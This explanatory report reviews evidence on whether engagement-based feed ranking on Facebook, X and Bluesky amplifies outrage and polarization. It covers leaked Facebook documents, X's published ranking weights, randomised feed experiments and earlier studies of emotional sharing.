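In 2017 Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less, and a long decline in personal posts continued. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used internal documents to describe the company's response in a Wall Street Journal article, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told product managers to focus on helping people interact with friends and family instead of helping them find relevant content. Facebook called the new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

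A like earned one point, and an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned five. Comments earned 15 to 30 points depending on their length, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. Facebook then adjusted the points based on whether the two people were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

The weights came partly from experiments. According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, Facebook gave some posts slightly more likes and others slightly more comments, then used the results to predict how many extra posts people would write after getting each kind of feedback. This is a sensible way to find out what keeps people posting, but it doesn't distinguish friendly comments from insults.

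Time spent on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had publicly predicted, and a company that judged its feed only by viewing time would have called the change a failure. But in tests that August, the new ranking slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day.

One memo said people found posts from close connections more meaningful. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined.

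### Complaints from publishers and parties

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. At 15 to 30 points each, those comments would have counted the same as 240,000 to 480,000 likes, before any adjustment for relationships. Peretti said his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

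BuzzFeed had a commercial reason to complain, since its traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018. But Breitbart, a combative right-wing site, lost 46%, which is hard to explain if the new formula simply favoured partisan anger. Facebook more likely reduced the reach of publishers in general, and their most divisive posts suffered least. If so, users may have seen less news overall, but angrier news. Hagey and Horwitz give no figures for how much angry news people saw in total.

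Political parties made similar complaints to Facebook's researchers, who wrote them up in April 2019. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Parties in Taiwan and India told the researchers much the same.

These statements are the most direct evidence that a ranking change altered what people produced, and some concern out-group hostility. But they are self-reports from professionals who might prefer to blame Facebook for their own tactics, and Poland was about to vote in European elections, which could also have increased hostility. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a security firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish public-affairs pages rose by 43%. But that count covers the 15 months after the clashes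 over Catalan independence in late 2017, which would have made people angrier whatever ranking formula Facebook used.

A separate 2019 report, which Owen summarises, found that the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns, and that angry reactions dominated many pages. Fox News drew nearly twice as many angry reactions as any other page. Fox also had a very large audience, so that total is weak evidence of how angry its average post made people.

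Facebook's staff particularly suspected one part of the formula, "downstream MSI," which raised a post's score if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. In early tests, false content spread less when Facebook reduced this term for posts about civic matters and health, and the company made the change for those topics in spring 2020. The tests are better evidence of cause than the parties' complaints because they targeted one term, but the reported result was about false content, not outrage.

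Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the change to other topics. According to her notes of the meeting, Zuckerberg was willing to test this but wouldn't launch it if it substantially reduced meaningful social interactions (MSI), the metric whose side effects the change was meant to fix.

### The weight of an angry reaction

Facebook added five emoji reactions to the like button in 2016. From 2017 it counted each reaction as five likes, but told the news site Mashable that reactions counted "a little more than likes". The Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) traces the later changes.

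| Date | Like | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Post's article left readers thinking Facebook had given extra weight only to the "angry" emoji, when it had given extra weight to all five emojis. The Cato Institute added that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" had far more influence on the feed.

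The objection is right about the totals. In a typical week, people clicked "angry" 429 million times, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. With five points for each emoji reaction and one for each like, anger earned about 2 billion points, love 55 billion and likes 63 billion. But the feed ranked posts individually, and angry reactions were concentrated on certain posts. Facebook's data scientists found them "much more frequent" on political and health misinformation, low-quality political news and toxic political posts. Giving every emoji the same weight could therefore lift the worst political posts while having little effect on most of the feed.

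Staff proposed cutting the weight of the angry button in July 2019. Managers rejected the plan at the last minute because they didn't want to treat some emotions differently from others. When Facebook finally set the weight to zero in September 2020, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence. Activity on the site didn't change, which is unsurprising because at its previous weight of 1.5, anger would have supplied less than 1% of the points from these three buttons.

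Merrill and Oremus report the direction of these effects but not their size, and none of the three outcomes is moral outrage or out-group hostility. In the same round of changes, Facebook also raised the weights of "love" and "sad" and stopped counting one-character comments. Longer comments still counted, so a long argument under a post could raise the post's ranking.

### Facebook's reply and the limits of the leak

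Zuckerberg said the 2018 change was meant to improve users' well-being, citing research finding that passively watching videos was worse for people than talking to friends. The documents also show a business motive, which was the decline in engagement. The two motives are compatible. An employee connected them in an internal training video, saying that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them.

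Facebook spokesman Andy Stone responded to the Journal's report by saying, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." He pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. This is a good answer to the claim that the ranking change caused the world's divisions, but Facebook's staff had made a smaller claim. Old divisions may explain why attacks on opponents drew so many comments, but they don't explain why parties would report changing their posts after a new formula rewarded comments.

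Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimization. In August 2021 Facebook expanded tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom acknowledged that the company had decided that using engagement to rank posts on such topics did more harm than good.

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, chose which company documents to copy, and journalists chose which of those to quote. Many came from "integrity" teams, whose job was to look for harm. Such a team would have had less reason to write a memo if it found political discussion getting friendlier. But these employees had data that outsiders lacked, and because they were writing for colleagues, they had no obvious reason to make the company look bad.

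Facebook also made several changes around the same time. The extra weight on emojis came before the MSI formula, which raised the value of comments, favoured friends and reduced the reach of professional video. We can't tell from a complaint made in late 2018 which of these changes mattered. Outside researchers can't rerun the internal tests without the 2018 ranker and its users' private data. The documents are strong evidence that Facebook's staff believed the new formula rewarded angry political posts, and reasonable evidence that they were right, but they contain no estimate of how much angrier the whole feed became.

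### The weights X has published

Outsiders have X's weights but few internal studies of their effects, which is nearly the reverse of the record on Facebook. In the formula Twitter published in 2023, a predicted like had a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1 and a reply 13.5. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) note in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that a reply the post's author then engaged with had a weight of 75, 150 times that of a like. An author could do very well under such a formula by provoking critics and then arguing with them.

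These numbers also changed. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, quotes an early reading in which a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, twice the later figure. Narayanan mentions in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that Twitter had already updated the file once, which probably explains the difference. Twitter stored the weights separately from the code so that engineers could adjust them often.

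In the next major release, in September 2025, Bekavac and Mayer found 30 ranking weights, all set to 0.0, with the real values kept elsewhere. X published a rewritten system in January 2026 and released its weights in August. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of that code, lists about sixty predictions for each post. A like still has a weight of 0.5, but a reply now has a weight of 5, so a reply's weight has fallen from 27 times that of a like to 10 times.

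### Two posts under both sets of weights

Suppose a user follows two accounts that don't follow back. One posts that the city library will open on Sundays. The other posts that the councillors who voted against Sunday opening "despise working families". The user is more likely to like the first post and more likely to reply to the second. The scores below include only likes and replies, using their published weights.

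| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with 2023 weights | Score with August 2026 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library hours | 10% | 0.5% | 0.118 | 0.075 |
| Attack on councillors | 4% | 1% | 0.155 | 0.070 |

For the same user and posts, the attack ranks first with the 2023 weights and the library's hours rank first with the 2026 weights. The order flips when the reply weight drops below 6. If the posts differed more in how many replies they attract, the order would flip at a lower weight, and the cut to 5 might not change it.

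The comparison is a simplification, because X also replaced the model that makes the predictions. JOPR explains that the weights partly correct for how rare each action is, so a weight of 5 may not mean exactly the same thing in both systems.

The August code also has a rule for friends. If the user and the author follow each other, X adds 15 to the reply weight of the author's original posts, which makes it 20. The library post would then score 0.15 and the attack 0.22, so the attack would rank higher again. The rule seems to rely on friends' posts drawing friendlier replies than strangers' posts do.

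This is apparently the change that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, credited with cutting ragebait by an order of magnitude. He called it a "15x boost" in his post, according to 404 Media, but adding 15 to 5 multiplies the weight by four. X also moved people's replies higher under their friends' posts that month, as Moon (2026) reported in *X's Algorithm Will Finally Prioritize Replies From People You Already Follow*. Bier's figure may be accurate, but without the company's test results, outsiders can't tell how he measured ragebait or separate the effects of the two changes.

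X has kept adjusting the formula. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user named Mick reports from reading the December 2026 code that the weight on a predicted "not interested" click went from −43.2 in August to −55.72, while the weight on a like rose to 0.708. X has also started labelling posts that fish for replies, which are supposed to get no credit for predicted replies. Posts labelled as insulting people no longer reach the "For You" feeds of non-followers. Another rule, currently switched off, would cut the scores of posts from accounts a user doesn't follow by 70% if those posts got more than seven reposts per hundred likes, a pattern X calls "negativity".

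These rules suggest that X's engineers now treat some replies and reposts as signs of a bad post. Mick couldn't confirm that the reply rule is active, because the public code doesn't include the last switch that controls it. With any release, as Bekavac and Mayer point out, outsiders can't check whether the company runs the code it publishes.

Slashdot reports that Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that people outside the company can now run its ranker and scorer. Researchers could use them to score real posts under different weights, but the scores would not show how people would react to the resulting feeds.

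## Randomised experiments that change people's feeds

An audit can show that a ranked feed contains angrier posts than a chronological one, but not whether reading it for months changes people. To test that, researchers randomly assign people to different feeds and compare the groups later. They did this on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, on X in 2023, and on several platforms, including Bluesky, in 2024. Because random assignment should make the groups alike at the start, the feeds are the likely cause of any large difference that appears later.

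These experiments measure two kinds of outcome that news reports often confuse: exposure, which is what a feed shows people, and attitudes and behaviour, which are what people come to think, feel and do. The attitude researchers measure most often is affective polarization, or how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other. They usually ask people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

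### Facebook and Instagram without ranking

In late 2020, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on experiments around the US presidential election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting users to reverse-chronological feeds for three months and left the others on the usual ranked feeds.

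The chronological feeds on both platforms contained more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also contained less uncivil language and fewer slurs. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), the share of content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook rose by more than two thirds, and exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half.

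Facebook's ranker therefore nearly doubled the incivility people saw while reducing the amount of politics. Much of the extra incivility may have come from outside political news, such as from arguments among friends. Incivility is also only a rough measure of moral outrage, since a crude joke can be uncivil without accusing anyone and a furious accusation can be polite.

After three months, the two groups didn't differ significantly in affective polarization, polarization on policy issues, or political knowledge. People with chronological feeds also used Facebook and Instagram much less and, as Iyer notes, spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so some of them had in effect replaced one company's ranked feed with another's.

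Other experiments in the same project changed different parts of the feed and got similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) describes a test on 23,377 users that cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Participants saw less uncivil language, but none of eight attitude measures changed. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cut of about 70% in exposure to sources that repeatedly published misinformation. The study also found no effect on attitudes, even among people who had been seeing a lot of this content. The average user had seen little of it before the experiment, so the cut changed most feeds only slightly.

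Meta's involvement is a reason for some caution. Michael Wagner, the academic who evaluated the collaboration, concluded that the company had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence. But he also called the studies rigorous and carefully checked, so his criticism is more about the choice of questions than the findings.

### Emergency measures during the experiment

The experiment's control group used Facebook's usual ranked feed, but that autumn Meta had changed it with 63 emergency "break-glass" measures to limit false claims of voter fraud around the election. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Guess and colleagues hadn't reported these changes. Readers could therefore conclude that Facebook's ranker normally protects people from misinformation, when the protection may have been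 temporary.

Using a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy news fell by about 24% after the election. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

By a rough calculation, the emergency measures could explain nearly half of that gap. If the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content is indexed to 100, the ranked feed's share is 59. If the measures had cut the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them (59 ÷ 0.76), which is still lower than the chronological feed's share.

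That estimate could be too high or too low. The post-election drop covered only about the second half of the experiment, so 24% is too high for the whole period. But false claims probably surged after the election, so the measures may have had a larger effect than the 24% drop indicates. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently.

The dispute matters less for the results on incivility, because Bagchi and colleagues didn't measure it. If some of the 63 changes also reduced hostile posts, Facebook's usual ranker would have added more incivility than Guess and colleagues found. Outsiders can't check this, because Meta hasn't published the timing and effects of most of the changes. The null results on attitudes are also harder to interpret, because they compare a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the ranked feed.

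### Three feeds on Bluesky

Researchers can avoid hidden changes by building the feeds themselves, which the social network Bluesky allows. A team led by the psychologist William Brady used Bluesky to test three feeds on 2,000 Democrats and Republicans for eight weeks around the 2024 election. *Nature* published the results in May 2026.

One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, to imitate X and Facebook. Another showed the newest posts first. The team designed the third, which it called "diversified extremity", to reduce the influence of extreme users who post often.

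The engagement-based feed showed users roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. Those were the largest increases among the kinds of content the team measured, so they overstate how much the feed amplified divisive content in general. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives a lower figure of 57.3% for political posts alone after the election. The 80% may mainly describe moral outrage, or the two figures may come from different calculations.

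These are relative increases, so if 5% of posts in a chronological feed expressed moral outrage, an 80% rise would bring the share to 9%. Political posts were more common, at nearly a quarter of all posts on Bluesky. If a chronological feed had the same share, a 57.3% rise would make more than a third of the engagement-based feed political.

This is the most direct experimental evidence that ranking by engagement amplifies moral outrage itself, and not just negativity or incivility. It is a cleaner test than any comparison on a commercial platform because the researchers knew exactly what each feed was maximizing. But commercial feeds also account for quality and demote abusive posts, so a feed built to maximize engagement may be angrier than the feeds on Facebook or X.

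Some of the extra outrage on Bluesky probably came from the engagement-based feed selecting more political posts, which tend to be angrier than other posts. In the earlier Twitter audit, ranked and chronological feeds had about the same number of political tweets, but those in the ranked feeds were angrier. The growth after the election also suggests that how much outrage a formula adds depends on what people are posting and responding to that week.

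The effects on the participants were more mixed. People with the engagement-based feed overestimated how much others in their network disliked the opposing party, but they also underestimated how tolerant others were of toxic posts. Brady suggests that this is because toxic posts attract objections, and readers who see those objections may conclude that most people disapprove.

Participants with the engagement-based feed didn't post, like or share significantly differently from the others. This is weak evidence that such feeds don't change behaviour, because hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic, moral or emotional posts under any feed, and a moderate change in such rare behaviour is hard to detect. The low engagement does suggest that a small minority produces most of the reactions the ranker learns from, as in the model by Germano and colleagues, where the people who share most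 determine what everyone else sees.

The diversified feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement-based one. After the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more, and at other times their experience was comparable. Brady says outrage and toxicity fell because a few extreme accounts got less reach, without any judgment about content. However, Northwestern University describes the feed as also lowering the probability of toxic posts. If the formula did that directly, the drop in toxicity would be partly a result of the feed's design, but the finding on enjoyment would still hold.

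Bluesky's users lean left, and people who choose a small network may have unusual tastes. An angry feed might be more popular on a platform whose users go there to argue.

### Turning X's ranker on and off

Meta's experiment turned off the ranking algorithm for people who were used to it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested turning it on for people who had been using a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023 they recruited American users of X, 76% of whom used the ranked "For You" feed and 24% the chronological "Following" feed. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and surveyed 4,965 people at the end.

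The design gives two separate experiments, one measuring the effect of switching ranking on for the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and the other measuring the effect of switching it off for the 3,759 who started on the ranked feed.

A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each feed for some participants. News organisations supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feeds and 11.3% in the ranked ones. The share from political activists was higher in the ranked feeds (27.3%, against 21.5%), as was the share from entertainment accounts (51.6%, against 42.4%). The ranker favoured conservative posts more than liberal ones. Gauthier and colleagues classified posts by political leaning and type of account, not by emotion, so their experiment doesn't show how much outrage the ranker added. Milli and colleagues had found more anger in Twitter's ranked feeds a few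 months earlier.

The table shows how participants behaved and what they thought at the end.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
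| Had a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning feed ranking on raised engagement and shifted several opinions in a conservative direction by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Turning ranking off had no significant effect on any opinion measured, although that part of the experiment had three times as many people and so a better chance of detecting one.

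Affective polarization didn't change in either direction. People who switched to the ranked feed became more sceptical of the investigations into Trump but didn't like Democrats any less.

### Why switching off didn't undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Someone who follows an activist after finding him in the ranked feed will keep seeing his posts after switching back to chronological order.

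The evidence fits this explanation. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, and people who switched away from it didn't unfollow them. At the end of the experiment, the researchers also compared the chronological feeds of people who had started on the chronological setting. Those moved to the ranked feed had about 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who stayed on the chronological setting. The sample for this comparison was small, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

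The opinions in the table follow the same pattern. On Trump, Zelensky and policy priorities, the three groups that had recently used the ranked feed gave similar answers, and only the group that stayed on the chronological feed differed. Seven weeks on the ranked feed seem to have been enough to bring new users' opinions close to those of its regular users.

Still, nobody in the experiment had ranking switched on and then off again. The "on" and "off" comparisons involve different people, and those who started on the chronological feed had chosen it over X's default. They were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for hard news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but people who like to control what they read may also react differently to a feed they didn't choose. Many of those who started on the chronological feed had probably used the ranked feed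 before. If its effects always lasted, that earlier exposure should already have shifted their views, unless the ranker had changed in the meantime.

If the explanation is right, a chronological feed is a poor stand-in for a world without ranking. Facebook's users in 2020 had spent years choosing friends, groups and pages with help from a ranker, and switching to chronological order left those choices in place. Gauthier and colleagues point out that a 2018 experiment in which people stopped using Facebook did reduce political polarization. People who leave a platform no longer see the accounts they found through its ranker.

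### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching a feed between ranked and chronological order affects every kind of post, including jokes, sport and local news. To isolate the effect of hostile political posts, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the position of only those posts in their study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. *Science* published it in November 2025.

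The 1,256 volunteers used X through a web browser for ten days in the summer of 2024, with an extension that could reorder their "For You" feeds. The first three days served as a baseline. For the next seven, the extension worked like this:

1. It intercepted the feed before the user saw it and sent it to a server.
2. A language model picked out political posts and checked each for eight features, among them animosity toward the other party, support for political violence, and opposition to bipartisanship.
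3. A post with at least four of the eight counted as hostile.
4. For one group, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed. For another, it inserted extra ones that fitted the user's own politics. Each group had a control group whose feeds stayed the same.

This definition is close to that of out-group hostility, but it also covers attacks on democratic rules. Before the changes began, hostile posts made up 10.6% of the posts participants saw, or about 17 of the average user's 158 a day.

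| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Anger while using the feed, on a 100-point scale | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed, on a 100-point scale | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes in warmth to about three years of the long-term rise in American affective polarization. This makes the effects sound larger than they are, because two degrees on a 100-degree scale is a small change. The margins of error also run from almost nothing to more than four degrees.

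The changes in anger and sadness appeared only in short surveys inside the feed. When the researchers asked afterwards about emotions over the past week, they found no significant difference. The feelings probably faded quickly, though the later question's cruder five-point scale may also have missed a difference. The final survey came the day after the experiment, so it can't show how long the change in warmth lasted.

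Removing nearly all hostile posts and adding about a quarter more had effects of similar size. If each post had the same effect, the removal should have had about four times as much effect as the addition. The added posts may have had more effect individually because they agreed with the reader's politics, so they were likely to attack the party the reader then rated, while the removed posts included attacks from both sides. The margins of error are wide, so the similarity could also be a coincidence.

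Most participants (74%) said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, and the changes made no significant difference to time spent, likes or reposts. A platform could apparently remove a lot of hostility without losing much engagement, at least for a week.

In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues also found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than milder political ones. This does not necessarily contradict the idea that a ranker promotes hostility because people engage with it, since X's ranker had already selected these posts as ones each user was likely to engage with. A mild post that reaches the feed must have some other attraction, so the two kinds could get equal engagement in a ranked feed even if hostile posts got more in an unranked one.

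### Six months of gentler feeds

A week is short, and paid volunteers may behave unusually for that long. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer test, which ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit. A browser extension gave each person either the platform's normal feed or one of five alternatives, which the team had designed or chosen through a competition.

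On average, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because people rated their own party lower. The researchers found no significant change in support for partisan violence, empathy for opponents or knowledge of the news.

Two of the five feeds had a statistically significant effect individually. One promoted compassionate and reasoned posts and demoted insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage. It reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations. A similar feed that promoted the constructive posts without demoting the hostile ones had no significant effect, although the two results were too close to show that demotion made the difference.

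The other successful feed added posts from 95 credible news organisations of varied politics, which made up to 15% of what people saw. It reduced polarization by 0.044 standard deviations. X's ranker had more than halved the share of posts from news outlets in 2023, so it may have been removing posts that slightly reduce polarization. But participants who got the extra news reported worse experiences on the platforms.

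People with the alternative feeds spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. This doesn't support the idea that platforms must show hostile content to hold people's attention. However, the extension changed feeds only on desktop computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones, so the experiment may understate the effects on both polarization and viewing time.

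### How the results fit together

The experiments agree fairly well about how feed ranking affects what people see. Whenever researchers compared an engagement-based feed with a chronological one, they found a substantial difference. The engagement-based feed showed people more incivility on Facebook and more moral outrage on Bluesky. The effects on attitudes are smaller and less consistent.

| Experiment | Length | Change in what people saw | Feelings about the other party |
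|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, ranking off | 3 months | Uncivil content down by almost half | No clear change |
| X, ranking on | 7 weeks | News outlets down 58%, activists up 27% | No clear change |
| Bluesky, engagement against chronological | 8 weeks | Moral outrage and politics up 37% to nearly 80% | Network seemed more hostile to it |
| X, hostile posts moved down | 1 week | Hostile posts down 91% | 2.1 degrees warmer |
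| X, hostile posts added | 1 week | Hostile posts up 23% | 2.5 degrees colder |
| Facebook, X and Reddit, alternative feeds | Up to 6 months | Varied by feed | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

People tend to keep following the same accounts after a ranker is switched off, which helps explain why switching it off did so little on Facebook and X. This can't explain why affective polarization didn't change on X when a ranker was switched on, so other differences must matter too.

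One difference is the platform. Political content and news made up only a small fraction of what Facebook users saw in 2020, but nearly half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected on X were political. A change in ranking could therefore affect much more political content on X. Facebook's ranking algorithm also reduced the amount of political content, while those on X and Bluesky increased it. Facebook's may have done so because it favoured friends over publishers.

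The experiments also differed in how much hostile content they removed. Piccardi and colleagues removed nine tenths of the hostile posts and changed little else, whereas switching to chronological order replaces one mix of posts with another. On Facebook, the switch showed people less incivility but more political and untrustworthy content. If less incivility made people like their opponents more and the other changes had the opposite effect, the effects could have cancelled out.

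Gauthier and colleagues suggest that opinions on current events shifted and party feelings didn't partly because the opinions were less settled. Most American partisans have disliked the other party for years, but in the summer of 2023 the investigations into Trump were new and people were still making up their minds. The study's measure of party feelings also combined affective polarization with party identification, which rarely changes, so it might have missed a two-degree shift in warmth.

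The Meta studies could also have missed an effect as small as the reduction that Stray and colleagues found, which is about the smallest that an experiment with thousands of people can detect. The lack of a significant effect in the Meta studies is good evidence against a large change in attitudes over three months, but it isn't evidence that the effect was zero, or that ten years of a ranked feed would have no more effect than three months.

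### Changing one feed at a time

All these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people on platforms with millions of users. Suppose a senator has 200,000 followers and 40 of them are in an experiment that pushes hostile posts down. She will never notice that her attacks on the other party get slightly fewer likes from those 40, so she goes on writing as before. If the platform pushed hostile posts down for everyone, she would notice within days.

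Audits have the same limitation, and it can be written as a formula. Let E(rule, pool) be the amount of outrage a person sees under a given ranking rule when the feed draws on a given pool of posts. An experiment with individual users measures

E(ranked, today's pool) − E(chronological, today's pool)

The full effect of ranking is

E(ranked, today's pool) − E(chronological, the pool without ranking)

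The experiment doesn't measure the outrage that a chronological feed contains today only because people have learned to write for ranked feeds. A larger sample or a longer experiment wouldn't fix this, because the treated and control groups read posts from the same pool.

Readers influence each other as well. Iyer notes that people with chronological feeds in the Meta experiment still saw posts from friends whose feeds were ranked. If angry posts in a feed make someone angrier, their relatives will also hear about it in conversation, whichever type of feed those relatives have.

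Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't estimate such effects. They expect a platform-wide change would reduce polarization more than their experiment did, because less polarized users share less polarizing content and people would have a reason to post more constructively. That is plausible for feeds designed to reward constructive posts, but less clear for a chronological feed, which rewards whoever posts most. If Facebook had switched everyone to chronological order in 2020, partisan pages could have responded by posting every ten minutes, and the fall in incivility might not have lasted.

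A platform could measure more of the effect on the news by randomising whole communities instead of individuals, for example by giving every user in some cities a different feed. Local politicians and newspapers would then have a reason to adapt to that feed. National ones would still write mainly for people outside those cities, so the experiment would miss part of the effect.

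## Sharing without ranking, and how publishers and users adapt

People shared angry stories before software ranked their feeds. Unlike reading a story, sharing it means choosing it for other people, who may judge the sharer by it. Even without ranking, a network could therefore spread outrage that few of its members would look for in private. Writers can also see from likes and shares what their audience rewards, and change what they write.

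### What readers emailed in 2008

*What Makes Online Content Viral?* (Berger and Milkman, 2011) tracked 6,956 articles that appeared on the *New York Times* home page between August and November 2008. About 20% of them reached the newspaper's most-emailed list. Editors arranged the home page, and the researchers adjusted for how long each article spent in each position. Human raters scored 2,566 of the articles for the emotions they evoked.

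The table shows how an article's chance of making the list changed when it scored one standard deviation above average on each quality.

| Quality | Change in chance of making the list |
|---|---|
| Anger | +34% |
| Awe | +30% |
| Anxiety | +21% |
| Positive language | +13% |
| Sadness | −16% |

For anger, that raises the chance from the average of 20% to about 27%, the same gain an article gets from 2.9 more hours as the lead story. One article that scored high on anger was "What Red Ink? Wall Street Paid Hefty Bonuses". It describes a wrong and a culprit, so at least some of this anger was moral outrage.

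Berger and Milkman think that people share what stirs them up, pleasantly or not, and that sadness makes them less inclined to do anything. At Upworthy, however, sad words attracted clicks and angry words had no clear effect. The two sites had different readers, but the contrast supports the suggestion by Robertson and colleagues that anger matters more for sharing than for private clicks.

Berger and Milkman gave 45 people one of two versions of a story about an airline damaging a band's guitars. Those who read the angrier version rated their likelihood of sharing it at 5.7 out of 7, compared with 3.4 for the milder one. The airline also refused to pay in the angrier version, so the versions differed in how badly it behaved as well as in how angry they were.

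A later study covered 95,282 articles from four British and American newspapers between 2019 and 2021. Cambridge Judge Business School reports that social media users were 1.91 times as likely to share negative articles as positive ones. In 2008, by contrast, *Times* readers were more likely to share positive articles. Most of those who shared articles emailed them to a friend or relative, and people may behave differently when they post in public. By 2019, social media users had also spent years in ranked feeds, which may have changed what they thought worth posting. The two studies can't separate these explanations.

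### Moral language on Twitter before ranking

Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, studied 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted words, such as "hate", that appeared on both a list of moral words and a list of emotional words. Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with about 20% more retweets.

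Twitter didn't rank its feed until 2016. The example tweets that Brady and colleagues print refer to the San Bernardino shooting, the Paris climate talks and a new Mormon policy on the children of same-sex couples, all from November and December 2015. We can't date the whole collection from a few examples, but they suggest that most of this sharing took place on an unranked feed.

The finding extends beyond outrage. For same-sex marriage, each positive moral-emotional word went with 92% more retweets and each negative one with 13% fewer. For climate change, negative words went with more retweets, and positive ones made no clear difference. Anger increased sharing on climate change but reduced it on same-sex marriage, which people were mostly celebrating at the time. Sadness reduced sharing on all three topics, as it had in the *Times* study.

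Results on other subjects are also mixed. *Negativity Spreads More than Positivity on Twitter* found that negative language, but not positive language, predicted retweets about the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri. But in tweets about COVID-19 research, *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* found that each positive word was associated with 7.5% more retweets, and negative words had no clear effect.

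### The letters X, Y and Z

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced the 2017 result from the original data, then tried the same method on six other sets of tweets. Moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two of them. In one of those two, about COVID-19, the relationship disappeared once they adjusted for things like the tweeter's number of followers.

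They also tested a deliberately absurd theory, that tweets spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. The number of these letters predicted more sharing in four of the six datasets, and it predicted sharing better than the number of moral-emotional words did in five. This may be partly because longer tweets contain more of every letter and more words of every kind. Burton and colleagues conclude that correlations in large social media datasets are weak evidence about why people share.

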